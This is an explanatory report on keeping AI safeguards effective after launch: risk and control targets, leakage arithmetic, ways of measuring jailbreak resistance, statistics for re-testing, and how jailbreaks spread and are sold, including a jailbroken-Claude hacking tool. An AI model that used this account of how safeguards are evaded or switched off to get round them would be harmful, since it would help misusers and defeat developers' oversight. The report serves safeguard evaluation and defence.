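# Keeping AI safeguards effective after launch: how they weaken, how to re-test them, and when to patch or withdraw a model

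## What a paired risk and control target is, and why it can lapse after launch

AI developers now release models that could help a user take steps towards building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected computer network. They defend this by pointing to safeguards, meaning any measures that stop people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Because the underlying model is the same, the case for releasing Fable 5 to the public depends largely on its safeguards working.

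A developer makes that case at launch, using tests it ran beforehand. The model then stays in use for months, while people look for ways round the safeguards and share what they find, the developer opens the model to more customers, and new tools make it more capable. Testing whether the launch judgement still holds six months later is hard unless the developer wrote down at the start what the safeguards had to achieve. A paired target records this by tying a measurement of how dangerous the model could be to a measurement of how well its safeguards must work.

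### From tolerated harm to a control target

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, adapted the vocabulary for such pairs from older industries to AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, which is the level of expected harm that a developer or regulator has said a model must not exceed. They prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, such as less than a given chance per year of a given number of million dollars in damage. Where the harm can't sensibly be given a dollar value, a described scenario can replace the severity figure, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

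Aviation has had a numerical risk tolerance for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the equivalent for AI through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. Otherwise, the tolerance is only implied by the chosen safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell what it is.

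A developer can't measure expected harm directly, so the next step is to translate the risk tolerance into indicators it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model could be, such as its score on a capability test, with a threshold attached. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The two are paired so that if the model crosses the KRI threshold, the KCI must reach a certain value, called the control target, to keep risk within tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the control target determine the third, so a developer that has set the first two can derive the control target.

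The link between them is a risk model, a step-by-step scenario of how harm would happen, with a probability on each step. Experts estimate many of the probabilities. One might ask them, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues give one complete pair, which they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. That pair concerns theft of the model. For misuse by customers, they suggest other KCIs, such as a score on a test of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) or the number of jailbroken exchanges per month. They concede that current methods cannot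 rigorously show that meeting a KCI keeps risk below the tolerance.

Campos and colleagues aim to keep risk below unacceptable levels "at all times", which implies that developers must keep meeting the control target after launch. They therefore want developers to keep measuring both indicators after deployment, and to pause development if they cannot reach the required KCI.

Companies have developed the "if" (the risk threshold) further than the "then" (the control target). According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds are the most common kind in biosafety. They measure risk less directly than a threshold on risk itself. In one example of if-then reasoning, OpenAI strengthened its protections before release when GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the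 company's own scheme (*Safety overview*, 2026). But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability, or showed that its pairs of thresholds kept residual risk below that tolerance. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse.

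xAI did publish a number. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test. The objection from ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was that xAI did not specify whether the figure held with or without jailbreaks. This is a serious gap, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still give way to a practised attacker. The figure is missing from the sections on misuse and risk acceptance in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which speak more generally of risk tiers and safety margins. An imperfect number that outsiders could have criticised and re-tested has given way to wording that they can't.

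### The safeguards a control target covers

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. The model usually remains capable of fulfilling them, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests, answers or both, and block the harmful ones. xAI uses filters that detect a narrow set of weapons topics and return a short refusal. After a block, the conversation can also continue with another model. As of August 2026, Anthropic redirected Fable 5 requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a less capable model. The company acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research.

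Identity checks let a developer offer more to vetted users. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would start Astra with a small group, including the US government and companies in its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and would widen access once it was confident in the model's calibration.

Account bans come later, after a developer has caught someone misusing the model. In its 2026 framework, xAI reserves the right to cut off accounts involved in a serious incident. A ban can't undo the exchange that exposed the user's misuse, and it is less effective when opening a new account is easy.

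Monitoring after the fact means checking usage records, user complaints, incident reports and public forums for signs of misuse. Developers can use it to learn whom to ban and what to repair, but it does not prevent misuse by itself. Monitoring can overlap with classifiers. For example, OpenAI described monitoring for Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

Developers stack these measures. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that developers test each layer alone to find weaknesses, then test the layers together because parts that work separately can fail in combination. A KCI for the whole stack is attractive because it condenses all this into one number. Safety engineers would still rank the stack below a product that is safe by design. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual hierarchy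 of protective measures assumes that even well-designed guards can fail or that people will violate them.

### Residual risk and a worked example

Three quantities connect the safeguards to the tolerance. Pre-mitigation risk is the added risk the model would pose with no safeguards. Residual risk is the added risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Leakage is the share of pre-mitigation risk that the safeguards fail to remove. So:

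residual risk = pre-mitigation risk × leakage

In an invented example, a model without safeguards would add 20 units of expected harm a year, where a unit is any fixed amount, such as a million dollars of damage. The developer tolerates at most 1 unit a year, so the control target is leakage of at most 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At launch the developer measures leakage of 2%, so residual risk is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 units a year, well within the tolerance.

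The illustrative model has less margin than it appears to, because leakage and pre-mitigation risk can rise together. Either one can reach two and a half times its starting level before the model breaches its tolerance, provided the other stays constant. But if each rises by 60%, to 3.2% and 32 units, residual risk reaches about 1.02 and exceeds the tolerance. Either increase alone would have left residual risk at 0.64, so a team that tracks only jailbreaks or only capability scores would see nothing alarming.

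The formula is always correct as arithmetic because it restates the definition of leakage. But a developer can misuse it by treating leakage as a fixed property of the safeguards, measuring it on a test and putting the result into the formula. Leakage is a share of risk, which can differ from the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests, but the one that gets through tends to come from a skilled and persistent user, and such users account for a tenth of the potential harm. Leakage is then nearer 10% than 1%, and residual risk is 2 units, double the tolerance. For the same reason, the 5% in this example is not comparable with xAI's 1 in 20, which counted answers on a test. Converting one kind of figure into the other is a separate measurement problem.

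The two factors also influence each other. Attackers may work harder to misuse a more capable model, so leakage rises along with pre-mitigation risk. Good safeguards may lead some people to go elsewhere before they type anything, which tests of blocked requests would not detect. A single expected value can also represent either frequent small harms or a small chance of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and suggest false precision, particularly where data are sparse and one risk consists of several interacting scenarios. The formula is therefore useful for noticing when an assumption has changed, but it is poor evidence that true risk is 0.4 rather than 0.7.

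### Four ways the pair can lapse

New jailbreaks are the most familiar cause, and they can appear without any change to the model or its safeguards. When someone finds a prompt or technique that the launch tests missed, leakage rises a little. It rises much further if that person shares the method, because using a jailbreak takes far less skill than finding one. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests.

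Wider access can change both factors. More users means more potential misusers, which raises pre-mitigation risk, and the new users may behave differently from those the developer based its estimate on. A leakage figure from a few vetted security firms is weak evidence about leakage among the general public. With its staged release of Astra, OpenAI is trying to learn from a small group before expanding access, but it will still need new evidence at each stage.

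Capability can also grow after launch, through further training, better tools or more computing time per question. The same leakage then lets through more harm, so the control target has to be stricter. Developers sometimes allow for this in advance when moving from one version to the next. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 because the newer model was stronger at cyber tasks, and Anthropic was still improving its classifiers.

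The fourth cause is that somebody switches a safeguard off or misconfigures it, and nobody notices. In the illustrative example, suppose an update leaves the safeguards off in one product that carries a tenth of the risk. Leakage in that product is 100%, so overall leakage is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%. Residual risk rises to about 2.4 units, although every test on the main product still shows 2% leakage. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, requires the safety margin to take account of the possibility that someone might circumvent, deactivate or subvert mitigations.

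An episode at OpenAI illustrates that a safeguard protects only where it is running, though the episode was neither silent nor a case of customer misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company's production safeguards were down, as part of its testing procedure, during an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that, judging by retrospective tests, those safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, but it offers limited reassurance about periods when the safeguards are off.

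### Worse than before, or never as good as it looked

Suppose the developer of the illustrative model tests again six months after launch and finds leakage of 6%. Residual risk is now 1.2 units, and the pair has lapsed. Leakage may have risen from 2% at launch, or it may have been 6% from the first day and the launch test was too weak to detect it. Stelling and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons for checking safeguards over time, because safeguards may not perform as expected in deployment and threats may change even if the model does not.

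Launch readings depend heavily on the test. SC Media reported two results that Anthropic published for Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when the tests included no attempt at evasion. In automated red teaming, where software tries to defeat the safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time. The attacker had 400 turns and could rewind after each block. Anthropic cautioned that these tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative, and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones, so neither result is an estimate of leakage. Still, a developer with a 5% ceiling who took the readings at face value would pass one test and fail the other with the same safeguards.

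To tell the two histories apart, the developer needs to have kept the launch test and a working copy of the launch configuration. It can then run the old test on the present system. If the result is now also 6%, something in the safeguards has changed, and a faulty update is a likely cause. If it is still 2%, the extra leakage comes from attacks that the old test did not contain. Running those attacks on the launch configuration provides only limited evidence, because they will often succeed there too. A prompt that someone discovered in month four would usually have worked in month one. The developer therefore has to judge whether attackers could reasonably have had the method at launch. If it was already public, or a competent red team would have found it in a few days, the developer overestimated its safeguards. If it took a new idea or months of effort, the safeguards were about as good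 as the developer believed, and attackers have since improved. Some cases will fall in between, and people who find jailbreaks do not always disclose when they found them.

If the safeguard has decayed, the developer should repair it and re-test more often. If the launch figure was wrong, the model has been over its tolerance since release, repeating the same test every week would have given the same false reassurance, and other models that passed it are in doubt too. The EU code says a safety margin should reflect, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which gives the developer in the example a rough correction. Its launch test result was a third of the true figure, so until it has a better test, a new model with the same 5% ceiling should have to score below about 1.7%.

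## Choosing what to measure and how much testing is enough

The developer in the illustrative example has a control target of at most 5% leakage. Nobody can observe leakage directly, so the developer has to count something else and argue that the count is a good enough guide to leakage.

Developers and outside testers mostly use four measures: the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the money an attack would cost, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the share of harmful exchanges that a classifier misses (its false negative rate). Hours and dollars measure how hard the safeguards are to break. The two rates measure how often harmful material gets through in a particular test, which makes them easier to compare with a limit such as 5% but also easier to misread.

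### Expert hours and attacker cost

The best-known figures for the effort needed to break safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI measures how long one of its experts takes to find a universal jailbreak that reliably extracts forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests covered biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

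AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the extra effort has delayed jailbreaks but not prevented them. The 40-fold figure also describes only two systems, not the whole industry. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the AISI red team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others' took about 5 hours. Changing the type of request on a single model therefore made nearly as much difference as the six months did, and a target of "at least 5 expert hours" is meaningless unless the developer specifies the type of request.

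Davies attributes the improvement mainly to the money and work companies put into defences, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The evidence is a public attack competition, where a model's score on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will take at least as many hours to break as the last one.

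In May 2026 the red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies the model) reports a similar result, according to the security company Penligent. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and these jailbreaks kept working throughout long hacking tasks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones. We can't tell whether safeguards have become stronger or weaker by comparing six hours for hacking in 2026 with seven for biology in 2025, because the domain changed as well as the date.

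Attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with software like that can do more in an hour than they could a year earlier. So if testers break the safeguards in 3 hours when it took 7 at launch, the safeguards may be no weaker than they were. One remedy is to have the new testers also attack an old system that nobody has altered. If they break it in half the time it used to take, the tools or the testers have improved.

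Davies calls time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason it is rough. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, however long they have already tried, then a single search that ends after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 2 to about 280 hours. AISI's comparison is more reliable than a single timing because one system was broken with a known attack and the other required a new one. But a developer that wants to detect a drop from 7 hours to 4 would need many experts working separately.

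The hours experts need to find an attack also don't measure what happens after they find it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but that difference stops mattering once somebody posts a working one. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A developer can inflate the number of hours by hiring weaker testers, giving them little information about the system, or reporting only the figure for its best-defended category. It can also patch the one attack they found and start counting again with the same testers, who have already used their best ideas.

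Attacker cost is the estimated price of the hours, computing and accounts that an attack needs. FAR.AI, a research organisation, uses this measure, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for two of the four models it tested. A developer can compare such a figure with the budget of a plausible attacker, but the figure is only as good as its assumptions. A hypothetical attack that takes 40 hours and $2,000 of computing costs $6,000 if the attacker's time is valued at $100 an hour, but $4,000 at $50 an hour, even though the safeguards are the same. A developer could therefore make its safeguards look stronger by assuming a higher hourly rate. The estimate can also exceed what attackers actually spend, because many people look for jailbreaks unpaid, for fun, and once a jailbreak is public, others can use it for almost nothing.

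For cyber misuse, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that work for a single task. Serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and the company argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. That holds if one refusal ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each request has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who needs an unbroken run succeeds about 0.5% of the time, while one who can simply retry blocked steps finishes in about 56 requests on average. The argument therefore depends on what the attacker loses when blocked, such as an account or a working session, and anyone testing it has to report whether the attacker was allowed to retry. Anthropic's automated red teaming of Fable 5 let the attacker rewind after each block, which is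 the harsher assumption for the safeguards.

### Answer rates and missed detections

To measure the share of harmful requests that a model answers, a developer writes a set of requests it should refuse, sends them all, and counts the answers. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) set a target of fewer than 1 in 20 answered, with questions it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. xAI kept the target in the December revision but dropped it in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. Under that framework, xAI instead makes an overall judgement based on all the evidence, including red teaming by human experts.

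That change has some merit, since expert attackers find weaknesses that a list of questions won't. ailabwatch had already complained that xAI never said whether it met the target, and that meeting it would have been little evidence of safety. The target also covered only biology and chemistry. For cyber attacks, xAI relied in 2025 on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests, because outside assessments placed its models below a human professional. By mid-2026, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. These were good reasons to add to the 1-in-20 rule, but not to drop it.

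The rule's main weakness was that more than 5% of attackers can succeed even if only 5% of requests do. Someone who rewords a forbidden question 14 times, with a 5% chance each time, has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, as this calculation requires, but a person who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

Results also vary widely with the choice of requests. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's safety training against cyber misuse, the model scored 99.8% on synthetic requests and 98.1% on requests from real use. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, however, OpenAI reports that it refused only 59%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. A developer that had promised a failure rate below 5% without naming a test set could have kept that promise with Sol on either of the first two sets and broken it on the jailbreaks. These figures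 are for the models without the classifiers around them, so they don't measure the failure rate of the product.

A developer can also lower its answer rate by padding the test set with crude requests that any model refuses, by training the model on the questions, or, most simply, by making it refuse nearly everything. Evaluations should therefore also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports both. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless biology prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much protection the other safeguards provide. Reporting only one of these measures would have hidden either the decline in safe responses or the drop in refusals of harmless prompts.

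The false negative rate applies the same idea to classifiers. Experts label a collection of exchanges as harmful or harmless, the developer runs the classifier over it, and the rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets pass. OpenAI instead reports recall, the share of harmful items caught. In an early result, its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts by red-teamers attempting six new tasks that stand in for creating novel biological threats, which is a false negative rate of 6.5%.

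Many systems have more than one stage, and the misses at each stage add up. In GPT-5.6, fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking, and anything that one of them flags goes to a slower model that judges whether to block it, so a harmful exchange is blocked only if both stages catch it. For example, if the first stage passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A developer that reported only the second stage's 95% would overstate how much the system catches.

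Combining the classifiers with the model's own refusals has the opposite effect, because an attacker has to get past both. Suppose each fails on 6% of harmful requests. Both will fail together on only 0.36% of requests if their failures are unrelated, but on 6% if they fail on the same requests. OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that they fail on different requests, but only a test of the whole stack can show how well this has worked.

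A classifier's false negative rate can understate how many harmful exchanges it misses. Every classifier has a threshold for how suspicious an exchange must look before it is blocked, and lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but raises false positives. A developer could easily report the rate at a low threshold and deploy the classifier at a higher one. The rate also leaves out harmful exchanges that the labellers did not recognise as harmful, such as a dangerous project split into innocent-looking questions.

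A rate is the better control target for the illustrative developer because the measurement is easy to repeat and sensitive to small changes. The rate should weight requests by how much of the risk they represent, since leakage is a share of harm. The developer also needs an hours target, because a rate on prepared requests can stay at 2% for months after somebody has found a universal jailbreak.

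### What the target has to record

A result recorded only as "2%, measured in March" can't be re-tested. The table shows what else the developer in the example would have to record.

| Entry | Illustrative target |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | One person without specialist training, with up to 40 hours and $5,000 |
| Product surface | Public chat app and developer interface; not the version for vetted laboratories |
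| Safeguard version | Model 1.0, classifier 3.2 at its standard threshold, and the standing instructions given to the model |
| Test set | 300 attack attempts that nobody has used to train or tune the safeguards, weighted by risk, with written rules for scoring |
| Passing result | At most 8 successes in 300 |
| Date | 1 March |
| Events that void it | Any change to the model, classifier or threshold; a new product; a higher score on the paired capability test; a public universal jailbreak; a serious incident |

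The definition of an attempt depends on the threat actor. OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. A test made of single questions would count isolated slips that matter little and miss an attacker who gets modest help in each of thirty conversations.

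The product surface matters because a company rarely has one set of safeguards. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes an answer, but Luna doesn't. Vetted biologists and security researchers get looser restrictions through separate programmes. A single leakage figure for "GPT-5.6" would average over all of these. The version entry also matters, because OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model, so a result for Sol's classifiers does not carry over to Terra's.

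xAI's 2026 framework gives a published example of events that can prompt a new evaluation. They are the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and any reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the risk have materially changed. xAI also commits to a full assessment at least once a year. The list covers the right ground, but "materially" leaves the decision to the company at exactly the moment when it would prefer not to re-test. Events that an outsider could check, like a new classifier version, leave less room for argument. They should include changes that the developer believes are improvements, because a patch for one jailbreak can open a gap elsewhere.

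After such an event, the target may still be met, but the developer no longer has evidence that it is, and needs new evidence before relying on the old figure again.

### Ways to re-test

The cheapest method is a fixed replay suite, a set of past attacks that the developer reruns against the current system. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Because the attacks stay the same, any change in the result comes from the system or from chance, since models don't answer identically every time. A replay suite is therefore the best tool for catching a faulty update or a safeguard that somebody has switched off. It can't test the system against attacks it doesn't contain. It also becomes less informative as the developer patches the system against the attacks it does contain, and eventually a perfect score means only that old patches still work. Storing several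 variants of each attack helps a little, by showing whether a patch blocked the method or just the exact wording.

A fresh red team looks for new attacks. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. This kind of testing can show that the launch test was too weak, which rerunning that test cannot do. But the results depend on who the testers are, how long they have and what they are allowed to see, so two rounds are hard to compare. If the testers find nothing, the system may be strong, or they may just have been tired.

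Software can do part of the searching for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue automated red teaming throughout deployment. Before the same launch, AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, which suggests that automated and expert searches find different jailbreaks.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for jailbreaks they report. They reach people a company would never think of hiring, and AISI lists them among the ways to defend against attacks that are already spreading online. A report can prove that a safeguard no longer meets its target, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that it still does, because the developer does not know how many people tried or for how long. A quiet month could mean that the safeguards held, that the reward was too low, or that someone found a jailbreak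 and chose to keep it. The developer can also cause quiet months by narrowing what qualifies for payment.

Sampling live traffic is the only method that examines real users' conversations. The developer draws a sample from the running product, and reviewers check whether the safeguards made the right decisions. This can expose a misconfigured product or a style of misuse that testers had not imagined. Serious misuse is rare, though, so random samples mostly miss it. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt (an illustrative figure), a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

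Reviewers can look at conversations that a classifier found slightly suspicious, but they learn nothing about attacks that raised no suspicion. Misuse discovered by other means is a better source. Suppose investigators trace 40 misusers through outside tips and find that the classifier had flagged 36. Its miss rate for that group is 10%, regardless of its results in laboratory tests. OpenAI includes conversations from its investigators in the set it uses to test its monitoring. Such samples probably still overrepresent careless misusers, because careful ones are less likely to be caught.

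### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer runs a number of independent attack attempts and none succeeds. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than about 3/n. More exactly, if the rate were higher than that, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time.

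Under the rule, strict targets require many trials. If 60 trials produce no failures, they support an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. An upper bound of 2% takes about 150 trials without a failure, and a bound ten times lower, 0.2%, takes about 1,500. One failure in 150 trials raises the bound from 2% to about 3%.

The illustrative developer measured leakage of 2% at launch. Suppose it made 150 equally weighted attempts, of which 3 succeeded. The upper bound is then just over 5%, so the test would have been too small to show at 95% confidence that the developer met its 5% target.

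The passing result in the table allows up to 8 failures in 300 trials. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 2% pass this test about 85% of the time, and safeguards at 5% pass less than 5% of the time. The shortest test that can support a 5% ceiling is 60 trials with zero failures, but safeguards at 2% would pass it only about 30% of the time, and the developer would have to investigate the other 70% even though the safeguards were fine. The target therefore needs about five times as many trials as the minimum, mostly to avoid false alarms.

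Testers can save some of that work by stopping early when the answer is clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because a developer that keeps adding trials until the result drops below its ceiling will pass safeguards that should have failed.

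The same arithmetic applies to the search for universal jailbreaks, with hours in place of trials. If experts spend 1,000 hours and find none, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 members of the public then spend 10 hours each, or 100,000 hours in total, and are as productive as the experts, they could find up to 300. Most of them are less skilled than a professional red team, so the real number would probably be lower, but some are just as good, and only one person needs to find a universal jailbreak and share it.

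A better safeguard would look the same in the test. If the true rate were 1 jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour search would find nothing about 90% of the time, but the public would still find about ten in 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the public would find fewer than one on average in that time, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a jailbreak, or 150 people working 2,000 hours each for a year. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a developer should treat a clean search as evidence that the next jailbreak will take a while to find. Its control target must depend partly on how fast it can find and fix failures after launch.

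### Why the trials are rarely independent

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are drawn independently from the same pool and that the pool resembles what attackers will do. Safeguard tests usually violate both assumptions.

Test sets often contain many versions of a few ideas. Imagine, as an illustration, 150 attempts made from 10 harmful requests, each in 15 wordings. If all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has really run 10 trials, and a clean result bounds the rate at about 26% instead of 2%. Usually the truth lies in between, and statisticians have a standard correction:

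effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, the 150 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%. The developer can't estimate r from a test with no failures, since every result is the same, and has to use earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

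The same discount applies to automated search. A single attack program tends to repeat similar attacks, so OpenAI's 700,000 processor-hours were not 700,000 independent attempts. Ten times as much computing may just produce ten times as many attempts of the kinds the program already handles well.

Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. A test estimates how often a randomly chosen request gets through, but attackers watch what the system blocks, change the request, and try again near whatever almost worked. When they find a gap, they use it every time. Safeguards that fail on 1 request in 1,000 could pass a large random test and still let one patient person through on nearly every request from the second week onwards. Davies says that each time the defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. As attacks change, the requests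 sampled at launch no longer represent the ones that matter.

One partial answer is to count a whole campaign by one attacker as a trial, instead of a single request. The attacker has a fixed budget and may adapt freely within it. Campaigns by separate people with different methods are much closer to independent, so 3/n can then apply to them. Supporting a claim that at most 2% of such attackers succeed would take about 150 campaigns without a success, which is 6,000 hours of skilled work at 40 hours each. If a developer can run only 20 campaigns and none succeeds, the bound is about 14%, and the developer should publish that figure rather than a smaller one based on thousands of related prompts.

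Reusing one test set biases the results in a way that is easy to miss. Each time the developer fixes the failures it found, it fits the safeguards more closely to those particular attempts, and the score improves faster than the protection does. This happens even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose the safeguards have a true failure rate of 5%, and passing a test requires no failures in 60 attempts. They have about a 5% chance of passing. If engineers make 20 small adjustments that change which attempts get through without changing the overall failure rate, and test after each one, the chance that at least one version passes is about 61%. The developer would then ship that version, mistakenly believing that the last adjustment had worked.

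Keeping some attempts sealed protects against this. The illustrative developer could commission 600 attempts from the same authors at the start and use 300 at launch. Those 300 then go into the replay suite, where engineers may study them freely. The other 300 stay sealed until the first re-test. Because one half may be harder than the other, the developer should run the second half on its saved copy of the launch system as well as on the current one. If the current system lets 15 attempts through and the launch copy lets through 14, the safeguards have hardly changed and the launch test was too easy. If the launch copy lets through only 5, the safeguards have weakened since launch. Neither half contains attacks invented after the authors finished writing, so the developer still needs a fresh red team to look for those.

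## Keeping track of new, shared and withheld jailbreaks

A red team is a small group that works to a deadline and reports its findings to the developer. After launch, anyone with an account can attack the safeguards for as long as the model is available. People who find a jailbreak can post it publicly or keep it to themselves, in which case leakage may rise without the developer noticing.

### How jailbreaks spread

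An early study, *Do Anything Now* (2023), tracked jailbreak prompts across forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites from December 2022 to December 2023, and found 803 accounts that had shared at least one. About 79% of these shared only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active one refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, quickly adapting them to newer models. A red team hired for the weeks before a launch can't match that persistence. The count leaves out anyone who found a jailbreak but didn't post it where the researchers were looking.

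Many of these people don't want to work for the developer. In August 2025 a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator jailbroke OpenAI's new gpt-oss models. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), OpenAI had launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge alongside the models, but Pliny announced the jailbreak on X instead of submitting the findings privately.

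Most jailbreaks don't spread far. *Do Anything Now* sorted 1,405 prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families were small, each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The 11 largest lasted an average of 208 days, and each was shared by an average of 24 accounts across seven sources, probably because people copy and vary what works. A family usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord, then an average of 23 days later on prompt-sharing websites, where users could copy and paste the prompts.

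Jailbreaks can also be built into tools and sold. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude on 31 March 2026 and by 21 June was marketing a hacking tool with Claude jailbreaks built in. The claims about what the tool can do come from the seller's own advertising, but the dates suggest that a developer may have less than three months after a tutorial is published before jailbreaks are marketed to people who never read it. The seller said he had bought his access to Claude from a reseller for $4, so an account ban would have cost him very little.

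Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, warned in April 2025 of two that affected a number of AI services (*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, 2025). Such jailbreaks seem to be the exception. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models, rewording each in 71 ways. About 2% of attempts succeeded, and only 17% of the rewording strategies had meaningful success across several model families. A jailbreak for a competitor's model will therefore usually fail on a developer's own model, but the developer can't assume so and can check each one with little effort.

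### How fast a detector goes out of date

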